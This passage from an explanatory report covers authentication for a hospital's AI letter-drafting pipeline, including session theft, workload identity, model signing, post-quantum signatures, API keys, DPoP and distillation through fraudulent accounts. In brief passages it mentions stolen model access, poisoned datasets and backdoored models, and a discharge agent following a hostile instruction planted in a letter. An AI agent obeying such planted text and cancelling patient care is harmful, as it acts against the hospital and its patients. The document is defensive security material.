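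A hardware key suits a ward because the clinician can carry it, and removing it can lock the screen. An hour is probably too long to leave an idle session open on a computer that anyone can walk up to. The hospital can set a shorter limit without much inconvenience, since NIST lets an AAL2 user resume an idle session with only a password or fingerprint.

The few people who administer the storage can usually copy the weights, so AAL3 is worth the expense for them. If engineers already carry suitable hardware keys, the hospital may find it simpler to require AAL3 from them at all times than to maintain two sets of rules.

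### What a strong login leaves open

After a successful login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small file that usually works as a bearer token. Malware can copy the cookie and send it to an attacker, who can then use the session without the password or passkey. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that software alone cannot reliably prevent this, because malware can read the same files and memory as the browser.

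Google's remedy applies proof of possession to browser sessions. At login, Chrome creates a key pair in the computer's security chip, and the private key cannot leave the chip. The site issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome must use the private key to get each new one, so a stolen cookie works only until it expires.

Since May 2026 this protection has been on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft but give no figure. The hospital would have to add the feature to its own ward software. If staff reach that software through single sign-on, where one login opens several services, the protection does not yet carry over from the login service to the ward software.

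Device-bound sessions don't replace passkeys. In a live relay, the attacker's own browser completes the login, so the new key pair would be on the attacker's computer.

Account recovery is often an easier target. An attacker can phone the help desk, claim to be an engineer who has lost a key, and ask for a temporary password. Knowing the engineer's manager, staff number and last place of work doesn't prove the caller's identity, because an attacker could have researched them. Google found that asking for a phone number already on the account stopped only 26% of phishers.

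People do lose access, so the hospital can't refuse to help them. In one Google experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked to use it. The hospital would do better to give each person two keys at the start and store one somewhere safe. If someone loses both, the help desk should call back on a number already in the staff records and have a manager confirm the request. The administrator who can export the model should have to appear in person with identification. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore access after a lost passkey, but their confidence doesn't show that they could recognise an impostor.

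Push approval has a different weakness. An attacker who has the password can keep sending prompts until the user accepts one by mistake or to make them stop. Number matching helps because the user must type a number from the login screen into the phone, and a user who isn't logging in can't see that number. It doesn't stop a live relay, since the fake page can display the real number. Passkeys remove both problems, so number matching makes most sense as a temporary measure for older software.

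Malware on the device is the hardest threat to defend against. A hardware key keeps its private key secret, but once the engineer logs in, malware can send requests from the engineer's own browser. Device-bound sessions don't prevent this, because the requests come from the right device. Pogorelec reports that Yubico and Okta recommend checking a device's health before a session opens and continuing to assess risk afterwards. Such checks can detect missing updates or known malware but may miss new malware. The hospital can reduce the risk more directly for the administrator by providing a separate computer with no email or general web browsing.

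### Step-up authentication

Step-up authentication requires fresh proof of identity before a dangerous action, even from someone who is already logged in. Suppose the administrator logs in at nine and a thief copies the session at eleven. When the thief tries to export the model, the export service sends a new challenge that the administrator's hardware key must sign. The thief doesn't have the key, so the export fails. Without this step, a session that met AAL3 at nine could authorize an export almost twelve hours later.

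The export service has to make this check itself. If only the web page checks for the key, a thief can skip the page and send a request straight to the service. The approval should also apply to one particular export and expire within a few minutes.

The same protection suits bulk downloads of letters and changes to logging. It is essential for adding a new key to an account or changing the recovery details, because otherwise a thief with a stolen session could register another key and keep access long after the session cookie expired.

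Malware can still trick an administrator into approving the wrong action. Most hardware keys have no screen, so an administrator who touches the key to approve a routine change may instead approve an export submitted by the malware. Showing the details on a separate device gives the administrator a chance to notice the switch, and requiring a second person's approval adds protection if the administrator misses it.

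Requests for fresh proof have to be rare enough that people read them. A clinician who had to touch a key for every letter would soon do it automatically, and the touch would offer little protection against a fraudulent request. Yubico and Okta also recommend a key touch or biometric scan before an AI agent carries out work on someone's behalf. That would be reasonable for an unusual request, but if a discharge agent that books dozens of appointments a day asked for one each time, its users would soon stop paying attention.

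## How do the machines and files in an AI pipeline prove they are genuine?

The hospital's training job starts at two in the morning, when nobody is there to touch a hardware key, but it still has to prove its identity to the server that stores the letters. The model it produces then has to reach the wards without anyone swapping the file on the way.

The usual shortcut is a stored key. An engineer creates an access key for the letter store and pastes it into the training script. The script goes into a shared code repository, whose history keeps the key even after someone deletes the line. Notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results, are often worse, because colleagues pass them around and the results may include a printed key. A container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, is built in layers, so a key deleted in a later layer is still readable in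 an earlier one.

A stored key is usually a bearer credential, meaning anyone who has it can use it from anywhere. It often works for years because people put off changing a key that several scripts share. A password vault can replace keys on a schedule and log who used them, but a script still needs a stored key to open the vault. The engineering blog youngju.dev (2026) argues that handing out secrets no longer works when machine identities outnumber human accounts by ten to one or more. The alternative is workload identity, in which a program receives credentials based on where it runs and who launched it.

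### How SPIRE identifies a program

The main open standard for proving a program's identity is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone. It defines a format for program names, a signed document (usually a certificate) that proves a name, and a local interface through which programs collect their documents. A name looks like a web address, with the hospital's domain followed by a path such as "training/reader".

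SPIRE is software that implements the standard. It has a central server, which acts as a certificate authority, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's developers call the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI agents.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how the two work together on a rented cloud machine:

1. An engineer registers the training program with the server. The entry pairs a name with the properties a program must have to receive it, such as its machine, user account and container.
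2. The helper starts up and proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it fetches an identity document from Amazon and passes it to the server, which asks Amazon to confirm it. This is *node attestation*.
3. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and sends it only the entries that apply to that machine.
4. The helper asks the server to sign a certificate for each entry, and keeps the results ready.
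5. The training program starts and asks the helper for its identity, without presenting a password. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking, then looks up that process's properties. This is *workload attestation*.
6. If the properties match an entry, the helper hands over the certificate and its private key.

The certificates might last an hour, and SPIRE replaces them automatically. A hospital that owns its machines can use a key inside a security chip as proof for step 2, or a join token, which is a single-use password that an engineer installs. In every case, trust has to start with somebody outside SPIRE, whether the cloud provider, the chip maker or the engineer.

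The registration entries are effectively the security policy, and careless entries undermine the other checks. Encryption Consulting, which sells advice on such systems, warns that under loose policies any program on an attested machine can claim any identity registered there. If the hospital's entry specifies only the machine, a clean-up script on it could collect the training job's certificate. An intruder with full control of the machine is harder to stop, because they can imitate any process and read the helper's stored keys. Step 3 limits the damage to the identities registered for that machine, so it is safer to keep the training job and the release software on separate machines.

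Workload attestation also doesn't show that a program behaves well. A training script that someone has tampered with will pass if it runs in the right place under the right account. The hospital can require one exact container image, but must then update the entry after every approved change. Stricter forms of attestation, which use hardware to measure the software, can be used to decide which machines receive the key to an encrypted model. An AI agent can also have a workload identity, but that identity doesn't show which user the agent is working for.

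### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that protects connections to websites. Normally only the website presents a certificate, and the visitor logs in some other way. In *mutual TLS*, both sides present a certificate.

When the training job connects to the letter store, the two programs exchange fresh random values and agree on encryption keys. The letter store sends its certificate and signs the exchange so far with its private key. The training job checks the signature, that the hospital's SPIRE server issued the certificate, and that the certificate names the letter store. It then sends its own certificate and signature, and the letter store makes the same checks. The fresh random values prevent an attacker from replaying a recorded exchange. A copied certificate is useless without the private key, although malware that can read the program's memory may steal both.

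Mutual TLS only authenticates, so the letter store still needs a rule about which names may read which letters. An easy mistake is to accept any certificate from the hospital's own certificate authority, which would let the program that monitors disk space read patients' letters.

Sometimes a load balancer between two programs ends the TLS connection and starts another, so the receiving program doesn't receive the sender's certificate. SPIRE can issue a signed token for these cases. The token is easier to steal and reuse than a certificate with its key, but Evertrust, a certificate-management company, notes that a program requests each token for a particular audience. A token for the booking system won't work at the letter store if the letter store checks the token's audience field.

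### Swapping a build identity for a cloud credential

A build system tests and packages code whenever engineers approve a change. It often needs access to a cloud account, and engineers used to give it a permanent key. Large build services and cloud providers now support an exchange instead.

When a build job starts, the build service signs a token that identifies the job's repository, branch and workflow, and the cloud provider that should accept the token. The job sends the token to that provider, which checks the signature with the build service's public key. The provider then checks the token's details against the hospital's rule, for example that only the release workflow on the main branch may deploy models. If both checks pass, the provider returns a credential that expires within minutes or hours. The hospital stores no cloud key in the build system, so nobody can find one in an old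 log.

Most of the risk moves to the rule that decides which tokens can be exchanged for a credential. If the rule checks only that the token came from the build service, a stranger with an account at the same service could run a job and get the credential. Even with a precise rule, anyone who can edit the release workflow on the main branch can get it, so changes to that file need a second person's approval as much as changes to the model do.

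### One training run at the hospital

The training run needs at least three identities. The lifetimes below are plausible settings for a small system.

| Identity | What it may do | Lifetime | What a thief could do before it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter reader | Read the dataset approved for this run | 1 hour | Copy every letter in the dataset |
| Model writer | Add one new model version, without replacing or releasing any | 15 minutes | Submit a tampered model for testing |
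| Deployer | Tell the model server to load an approved version | 10 minutes | Bring back an older approved model with a known flaw |

A short credential lifetime protects the letters least. If the dataset holds 200,000 letters of about 5 kilobytes each, a thief could copy the full 1 gigabyte in 80 seconds over a connection of 100 megabits per second. The letter store should also refuse connections from outside the training network and stop sending data once the job has read each letter as many times as it needs.

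Expiry helps more against the other two thefts, because a tampered or outdated model does harm only once it is in use, and staff may notice before then. The hospital can more directly block someone who has stolen from the deployer by keeping a list of withdrawn versions that the model server will not load.

The separation works only if different programs hold the credentials. If the training program both reads letters and uploads the model, an intruder in that program can do both, even if the hospital has defined a separate identity for each task. A small upload program with its own account can collect the finished weights and upload them instead.

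Training may take days, and SPIRE keeps renewing the reader's certificate throughout, so an intruder who stays on the machine will receive every new one. Short lifetimes limit what an intruder can do with a certificate after copying it elsewhere, or after the hospital has shut them out. The hospital can cut off a compromised job by deleting its registration entry, but a certificate already issued may keep working for up to an hour unless the letter store itself blocks the name on it.

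### Signing models and datasets

A saved model may sit in storage for months after training. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format for signing it. The signing tool computes a hash of each file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into fragments for the model), and lists every file's path and hash in a manifest. The signer then signs the manifest once. The signature is kept in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

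The hospital's server recomputes every hash, compares the results with *M*, and checks *s* with the signer's public key. Changing one weight changes a hash, and changing the hash in the manifest to match invalidates the signature. The server must finish these checks before it loads the model, because some model formats can run hidden code when loaded. It must also load the same copy it checked, or an attacker could swap the files after the checks.

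A signer who keeps a private key for years has the stored-key problem again. The open-source project Sigstore avoids this by letting signers use temporary keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, or a build system presents its token, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that identity. The signer uses the key and discards it, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 of the model-signing tool, shows that the command for checking a model includes the identity the user expects and the login provider that confirms it.

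The hospital has to know in advance which identity its supplier signs with, such as a particular address at IBM, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own account and the signature will be valid. An attacker who takes over the supplier's account can even produce a signature with the right identity, so the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* tells signers to watch the public log for signatures they didn't make. For its own models, the hospital may prefer to use its own certificate authority, which the format allows, because it might not want a public record of every release.

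Several large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA signs each version of its models, and IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its Granite language models. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped build the tool, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting the format. But a signature protects only the people who check it, and checking can be fiddly. IBM's users must first make sure they have downloaded the full weight files and that nobody has added, removed or modified anything in the folder. They also tell the tool to ignore certain files, which the signature then doesn't protect. A hospital would do better to build the check into its model server than to rely on engineers remembering the command.

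The same method works for datasets. C2PA, an industry group that develops standards for tracing digital content, suggests in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that a dataset in a single file have one signed credential. For a dataset spread over many files, a top-level credential can list each file. C2PA says the hash can verify that no data poisoning attack has modified the dataset, but this is true only of changes made after signing.

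Likewise, a valid signature on a model shows only that a particular identity signed these exact files. It doesn't show that the training data was clean, that the model has no backdoor, or even that the model came from the dataset the hospital approved. Sharif, in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that Sigstore signatures on model files cover neither the origin of the training data nor the model's answers, and proposes a chain of signed records from the data to each answer. The hospital could build a modest version by having the training system sign a record of the dataset's hash, the code version and the finished model's hash. An investigator could then find every model trained on a bad batch of letters, as long as nobody had tampered with the training system.

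### If the signature algorithms fail

Certificates, signed tokens and model signatures are secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Most systems use RSA or elliptic curves, and P-256 is among the most common curves. A large quantum computer could break both. Engineers had mostly treated replacing signatures as less urgent than replacing encryption, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and read it years later, whereas a forged signature works only while someone trusts the key.

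That changed on 2 December 2026, when the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to *post-quantum* algorithms. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. The NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster move (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

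Officials haven't said which algorithms the discoveries weaken, so outside engineers are looking for hints in the advisory. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) notes that it tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but doesn't flag RSA. He concludes that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits.

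Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, answers Hurst's doubt well by pointing out that the new advisory tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems, although the earlier guidance excluded it and experts had rated P-256 as stronger. Google's behaviour supports the same conclusion. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Such authorities issued about a quarter of unexpired web certificates, according to Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, so Google is unlikely to have chosen the date lightly. None of this shows what resources an attack would require. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier has heard from a source that P-256 is broken but doesn't know the details. Petersson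 advises treating P-256 as suspect and replacing it according to a plan, without panic.

For the hospital, the most exposed key is the one its SPIRE server uses to sign certificates. To misuse a training job's one-hour certificate, an attacker must break its key within the hour. The server's signing key may last for years, and anyone who breaks it can issue a certificate in the name of any program. Hurst explains that Chrome's deadline doesn't cover private certificate authorities, so it won't prompt the hospital to replace this key. Long-lived model-signing keys are the next most exposed.

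Valsorda recommends moving private certificate systems to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm, with P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do* compares the sizes and speeds.

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing time (ML-DSA-44 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, a 256-bit elliptic curve algorithm | 32 | 64 | 0.15 |
| RSA with a 2,048-bit key | 272 | 256 | 80 |
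| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 |

In the simplest mutual TLS connection, each side sends one public key and two signatures, the authority's and its own. These total 160 bytes with Ed25519 and 6,152 with ML-DSA-44, about 38 times as much. The difference would barely affect a hospital server and is negligible next to a model file of several gigabytes, but it may be a problem for small devices with little memory.

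The new algorithms are less tested than the old ones. Otto reports that Anthropic published research in the same week that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA without breaking it in practice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that this research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Software bugs may be the more immediate danger. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argues for adding post-quantum algorithms to elliptic curves instead of replacing them. If a system requires both signatures to be valid, an attacker has to defeat both. Bernstein wrote before the December warnings, which make the elliptic curve half less valuable, but the extra signature adds only 64 bytes and still helps protect against a faulty ML-DSA program.

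Because any of these algorithms might fail, both the NSA and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) call for organisations to be able to change them again. The hospital first needs an inventory of every place that makes or checks a signature, including the build system, the model server and the login keys. Its programs should read the algorithm from a setting, and its machines need spare memory and processing power for larger keys.

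The hospital would need to first configure every program to accept the new certificate authority, then issue new certificates, and finally remove the old authority from every program's trusted list. If it skipped the last step, an attacker who had broken the old key could still forge certificates that the letter store accepted. Issuing the new certificates is easy because they are short-lived, and SPIRE replaces them all within hours anyway. Stored models take more work, because the hospital has to compare every old version it might want to restore with a copy it trusts, then sign it again.

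Hardware is the slowest part to change. The NSA warns that the algorithms built into a device may be difficult or impossible to update, so the hospital should ask about ML-DSA before it buys its next servers. Garrett says most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, and RSA signing may be too slow if the chip has to sign every connection. Moving the keys out of the chip would allow a stronger algorithm but make the keys easier to steal. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, keeping a P-256 key in the chip is still safer than storing a stronger key on disk, but the cost of breaking P-256 isn't publicly known yet.

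## How should a model provider check who is calling its model?

Certificates and short-lived credentials protect the connections between the hospital's own machines. Suppose the hospital also pays an outside company for a larger model, which drafts letters for patients with complicated histories. Model providers usually ask such a customer for an API key, which is much weaker than a certificate.

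### What an API key proves

When the hospital opens its account, the provider generates a long random string, called an API key, and shows it once. The ward software sends the key with every request. The provider looks up the account the key belongs to and bills that account. This method is so common because nobody can guess a key of that length and a student can start using one within minutes.

An API key is a bearer token, often with no expiry date. It proves only that the sender has a copy of the string. The provider can't tell whether a request came from the customer's software, a contractor's laptop or a thief. Colleagues often share a key, so the provider's log may not show which of them used it.

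Many keys leak because developers paste them into code that they then publish. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code on GitHub, counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, up 81% on 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Some of the rise reflects a 43% growth in public code changes, but AI leaks per change still rose by about 27%. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek alone. GitHub tries to block changes that contain a key, but keys from newer companies are much more likely to get past the filter.

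GitGuardian reports that code changes developers wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked credentials at about twice the usual rate. The agent may not be the cause, since people who program with AI may also be more likely to build software that needs AI keys. But OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes since-fixed flaws in Claude Code itself that let attackers steal a developer's API keys through a malicious code repository.

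Someone who steals a key can spend the victim's credit, resell the access, or send requests that would get the thief's own account banned. Some providers also store uploaded files in the account, so a thief with a hospital's key might be able to read patients' notes.

### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode is an open-source tool for programming with AI models. Its Console service lets a team share access to those models. An administrator stores the team's OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console. Console adds the key to each request, so a programmer who leaves the team doesn't take the key with them. The drawback is that Console holds many customers' keys in one place.

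On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. One user lost $400 from an Anthropic account and another lost more than $1,700, according to the Chinese news report *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (新智元, 2026). Some accounts automatically bought more credit as the thieves emptied them. Anthropic revoked every Claude key it suspected had leaked.

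Other services hold customers' keys in the same way. Secure Blink reports that Braintrust, which tests the output of AI models, told its customers to replace their keys after a breach of its cloud account. Sometimes the model provider notices a leak first. Trend Micro cites a customer of the web-hosting company Vercel who said that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April 2026, nine days before Vercel disclosed its breach. Only that customer has described the warning.

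The security firm Safeguard, which Poireault cites, advised OpenCode users to create a new key before revoking the old one, then test that the old one no longer works. That order keeps the hospital's wards running, but if a thief is already spending money or reading files, the hospital should revoke the key immediately and accept a short outage. Safeguard also warned against assuming that a key is safe because nobody has misused it yet.

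### Stronger credentials

The simplest improvement is to limit what each key can do. The hospital can create a separate key for each project, allow it to use only one model, and set a spending limit. If the wards normally spend $40 a day, a daily limit of $100 would have prevented most of a $1,700 loss. A monthly limit of $2,000 would not have, because a thief could spend it all in one night. Any hard limit also lets a thief cut off the service, because clinicians can't draft letters once the limit is reached. An alert at $60 would give staff some time to react.

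A short-lived token replaces the permanent key. The hospital's identity system confirms the ward software's identity, and the provider returns a token that lasts perhaps fifteen minutes, much as a build job gets its cloud credential. An old database of expired tokens would have been useless to the OpenCode thieves. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends short-lived tokens with automatic renewal as the default. It also recommends rehearsing revocation, and counts a rehearsal only if the team can revoke the credential. However, anyone can use a stolen token until it expires.

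In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates. If the provider ties each token to the caller's certificate, a thief needs the private key as well as the token. But a load balancer, or the proxy many organisations use to inspect outgoing traffic, can keep the caller's certificate from reaching the provider.

DPoP, the proof-of-possession scheme that Fett and colleagues specified, works through a proxy that terminates TLS because the client sends its signature inside the request. It protects against the use of stolen tokens about as well as mutual TLS does, and is often easier to deploy.

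### A DPoP request, field by field

The ward software sends its access token and a signed proof with each set of notes. The token contains a hash of the software's public key, and the proof has the following fields.

| Field | Content in this request | What the provider checks |
|---|---|---|
| typ | "dpop+jwt" | The document is a DPoP proof |
| alg | PS256, an RSA signature | The provider accepts this algorithm |
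| jwk | The ward software's public key | It verifies the signature, and its hash matches the one in the token |
| jti | A random identifier | No earlier request used it |
| htm | POST, the request type for sending data | It matches the request |
| htu | The address of the drafting service | It matches the address that received the request |
| iat | 14:03:07 | The time is recent |
| ath | A hash of the access token | It matches the token in the request |
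| nonce | A value the provider chose shortly before | It matches, if the provider requires one |

Many DPoP programs sign with ES256, which uses the P-256 curve. Each proof includes the public key, so anyone able to break P-256 could work out the private key from one captured request. After the December warnings, RSA with a 3,072-bit key is a safer choice until the provider supports a post-quantum algorithm.

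Suppose a thief finds a copy of this request in a badly protected log at 14:05. If the thief sends the token alone, the provider refuses it because the proof is missing. The thief can make a new proof with a different key, but that key's hash won't match the one in the token. Resending the whole request also fails if the provider rejects proofs more than a minute old.

A faster thief might succeed, because DPoP signs the address of a request but not its body. The thief could attach a different prompt to a fresh proof, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the provider has to store each proof's identifier until the proof expires, which Fett and colleagues leave optional. At 1,000 requests a second and a one-minute window, the provider would store 60,000 identifiers, or about a megabyte at 16 bytes each. That is easy, but a provider with several data centres also has to share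 the list between them fast enough to catch a replay.

WorkOS, which sells login services, promises in *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) that DPoP will make token theft "a non-event". That is roughly true if an attacker copies a token from a log, but not if malware uses the token from inside the ward software.

A student's main risk is a large bill, so a key with a low spending limit is enough, as long as the student keeps it out of published code. A company that already has an identity system for its programs should use short-lived tokens. The hospital should use DPoP or mutual TLS because it sends patients' notes, and it should keep the private key in a security chip if the chip supports a strong enough algorithm. If its provider offers neither method, the next best choice is short-lived tokens that work only from the hospital's network.

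### Who should be let in at all

DPoP shows that a caller holds the same private key as the program that first received the token. It doesn't identify who opened the account, so a criminal can pass this check as well as a hospital can.

Most providers start by asking for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. These checks do more to deter bots and prevent unpaid bills than to stop determined attackers. Some providers ask for more, such as OpenAI, which in April 2025 began asking API customers to verify their organisation with a government identity document before using certain advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

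A provider may also check the organisation, for example by looking it up in a company register, confirming that it controls its web domain, or asking who owns it. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. Ownership is harder to establish than a name, because many registers don't list the people or companies ultimately in control.

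Stricter checks make most sense for the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. The first participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations because they build or maintain critical software.

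In June 2026, Anthropic split its strongest models into two lines, Fable for ordinary customers and Mythos for approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) explains that safeguards in Fable 5 send some requests to a weaker model. A hospital that wants help with letters would probably never notice, but its security team might when testing the hospital's network, and would have to seek approval for Mythos.

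Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, individual security researchers can verify their identity online to get access, and a company can request access for its whole team. Researchers who want the most permissive models have to apply separately. With an identity document, OpenAI knows whom to ban if something goes wrong, but it learns little about what the person intends to do.

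Approving users also protects a model only as well as their credentials are protected. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes how a small group on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The group guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic usually uses. A member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors then used shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors. Locking keys to particular machines would have made this harder, though a contractor with a legitimate machine could still have let the others use it.

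### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defines distillation as using the outputs of a more advanced "teacher" model to improve a less advanced "student". AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Someone can also distil another company's model by asking it a great many questions, without stealing its weights. Each request may look like ordinary paid use, which makes distillation a useful test of identity checks.

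In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a single month. A programmer can easily use Claude that much, so a limit on each account's requests would not have caught the fraudulent accounts.

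A White House memo in April made a similar accusation, describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six companies had taken billions of tokens of text from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). CyberScoop quotes them as calling the campaigns the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

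China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying that they have no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate but object to how the companies got access. They listed several routes, including "transfer stations", which are grey-market services that pass requests on to a model. *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026) describes how these services are used to get around geographic limits. Stolen keys are another possible route. OpenCode linked its stolen keys to a large-scale distillation attack but did not name a culprit.

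| Route | Whom the provider sees | Effect of an identity check | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | Thousands of seemingly unrelated customers | The attacker needs many identities | Linking accounts by payment, network and prompts |
| A cloud company that sells the model | The cloud company's customer | Depends on the cloud company's own checks | Sharing warnings between companies |
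| A reseller or transfer station | One busy customer | None, if the reseller has passed the check | Making resellers check their own customers |
| Stolen keys | A genuine customer | None | DPoP and spending limits |

Identity checks help most with the first route. Under a rule like OpenAI's, an attacker would need 24,000 identity documents to open 24,000 accounts within 90 days, or about 6,000 to open them over a year. But an attacker could use fewer accounts and send more requests through each. With 1,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges in a month comes to about 530 a day per account, which is plausible for a small business. Collecting a thousand documents would be a nuisance, but probably not a serious obstacle for a large company.

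The agencies also reported that the companies switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one, so checking new accounts may mostly push these companies to resellers. Tiered access doesn't solve the problem either, because the models on general sale are valuable enough to copy. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of taking significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June, so if the accusation is true, Moonshot still had access to Anthropic's models months after Anthropic had publicly named it.

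To catch what identity checks miss, the agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns across accounts and sharing information between companies. They also suggest changing a model's responses when a provider suspects distillation, but this could harm honest customers. eSecurity Planet points out that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals. For example, a hospital might use a model to draft thousands of similar letters. If the provider quietly made the model's answers worse, clinicians might send out poorer letters without knowing why. An open refusal would be safer, though it would also alert a real attacker.

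### Privacy, exclusion and resold accounts

Identity checks create a new store of personal data that thieves can target. HODL FM's *Users’ API metadata exposed, company warns of potential phishing attacks* describes how an attacker copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, in November 2025. The attacker didn't get any prompts or API keys. Losing passport scans would have been much worse, since customers can't change their date of birth as they can an API key. A provider could have a specialist firm check each document, delete it and report only whether the person passed. That reduces the risk if the firm does delete the scans, but customers have to trust another supplier, and the attacker in this case breached a supplier. Asking for documents only from people who want the most capable models would at least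 keep the store small.

Checks on callers can also exclude honest users. Some have no accepted document or live in a country the provider doesn't serve, and even well-known organisations can be locked out. When OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, its staff first tried to fight back with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai, a company that US agencies named in their distillation advisory six weeks later.

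Trusted-access schemes are a partial answer because they let defenders prove who they are and then get fewer refusals. They work best for organisations that sign up before an emergency. A hospital under attack at night can't wait for someone to review its application, so its security team should apply in advance and keep an open model ready in case the application fails.

Resold accounts are the hardest of these problems. A person can pass every check and then rent the account to someone else. Locking the credential to one machine won't prevent this, because the owner can run a small program on that machine that signs and forwards the renter's requests. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, has argued that better detection will make it harder for companies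 to build their AI on distillation. The accusation about Fable 5 suggests that detection was still not good enough by the summer.

A verified identity gives the provider someone to hold responsible. The provider can ban the account owner under their real name, which matters to people who need the models for their own work, and it may be able to sue them for breach of contract. Suing the company that did the distilling looks harder. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to act on.

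## How does an AI agent prove what it is and on whose behalf it acts?

A model provider can use a verified account to identify which hospital to hold responsible for a request, but the hospital may still have to work out whether a doctor or an AI agent made it. Suppose the booking system still accepts passwords, and a cardiologist gives the discharge agent a staff number and password. A month later, a patient complains about a missing scan, and the booking log contains these lines.

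| Time | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Cardiologist 4821 | Booked clinic visit, patient 3307 |
| 14:02:13 | Cardiologist 4821 | Cancelled scan, patient 3307 |

The log would look the same whether the cardiologist clicked the wrong button, the agent misread a letter, or the agent followed a hostile instruction in one. The shared password also bypasses a limit the hospital designed, because the cardiologist's account can cancel appointments and the agent's own account could not. And the hospital can't stop the agent without locking out the cardiologist.

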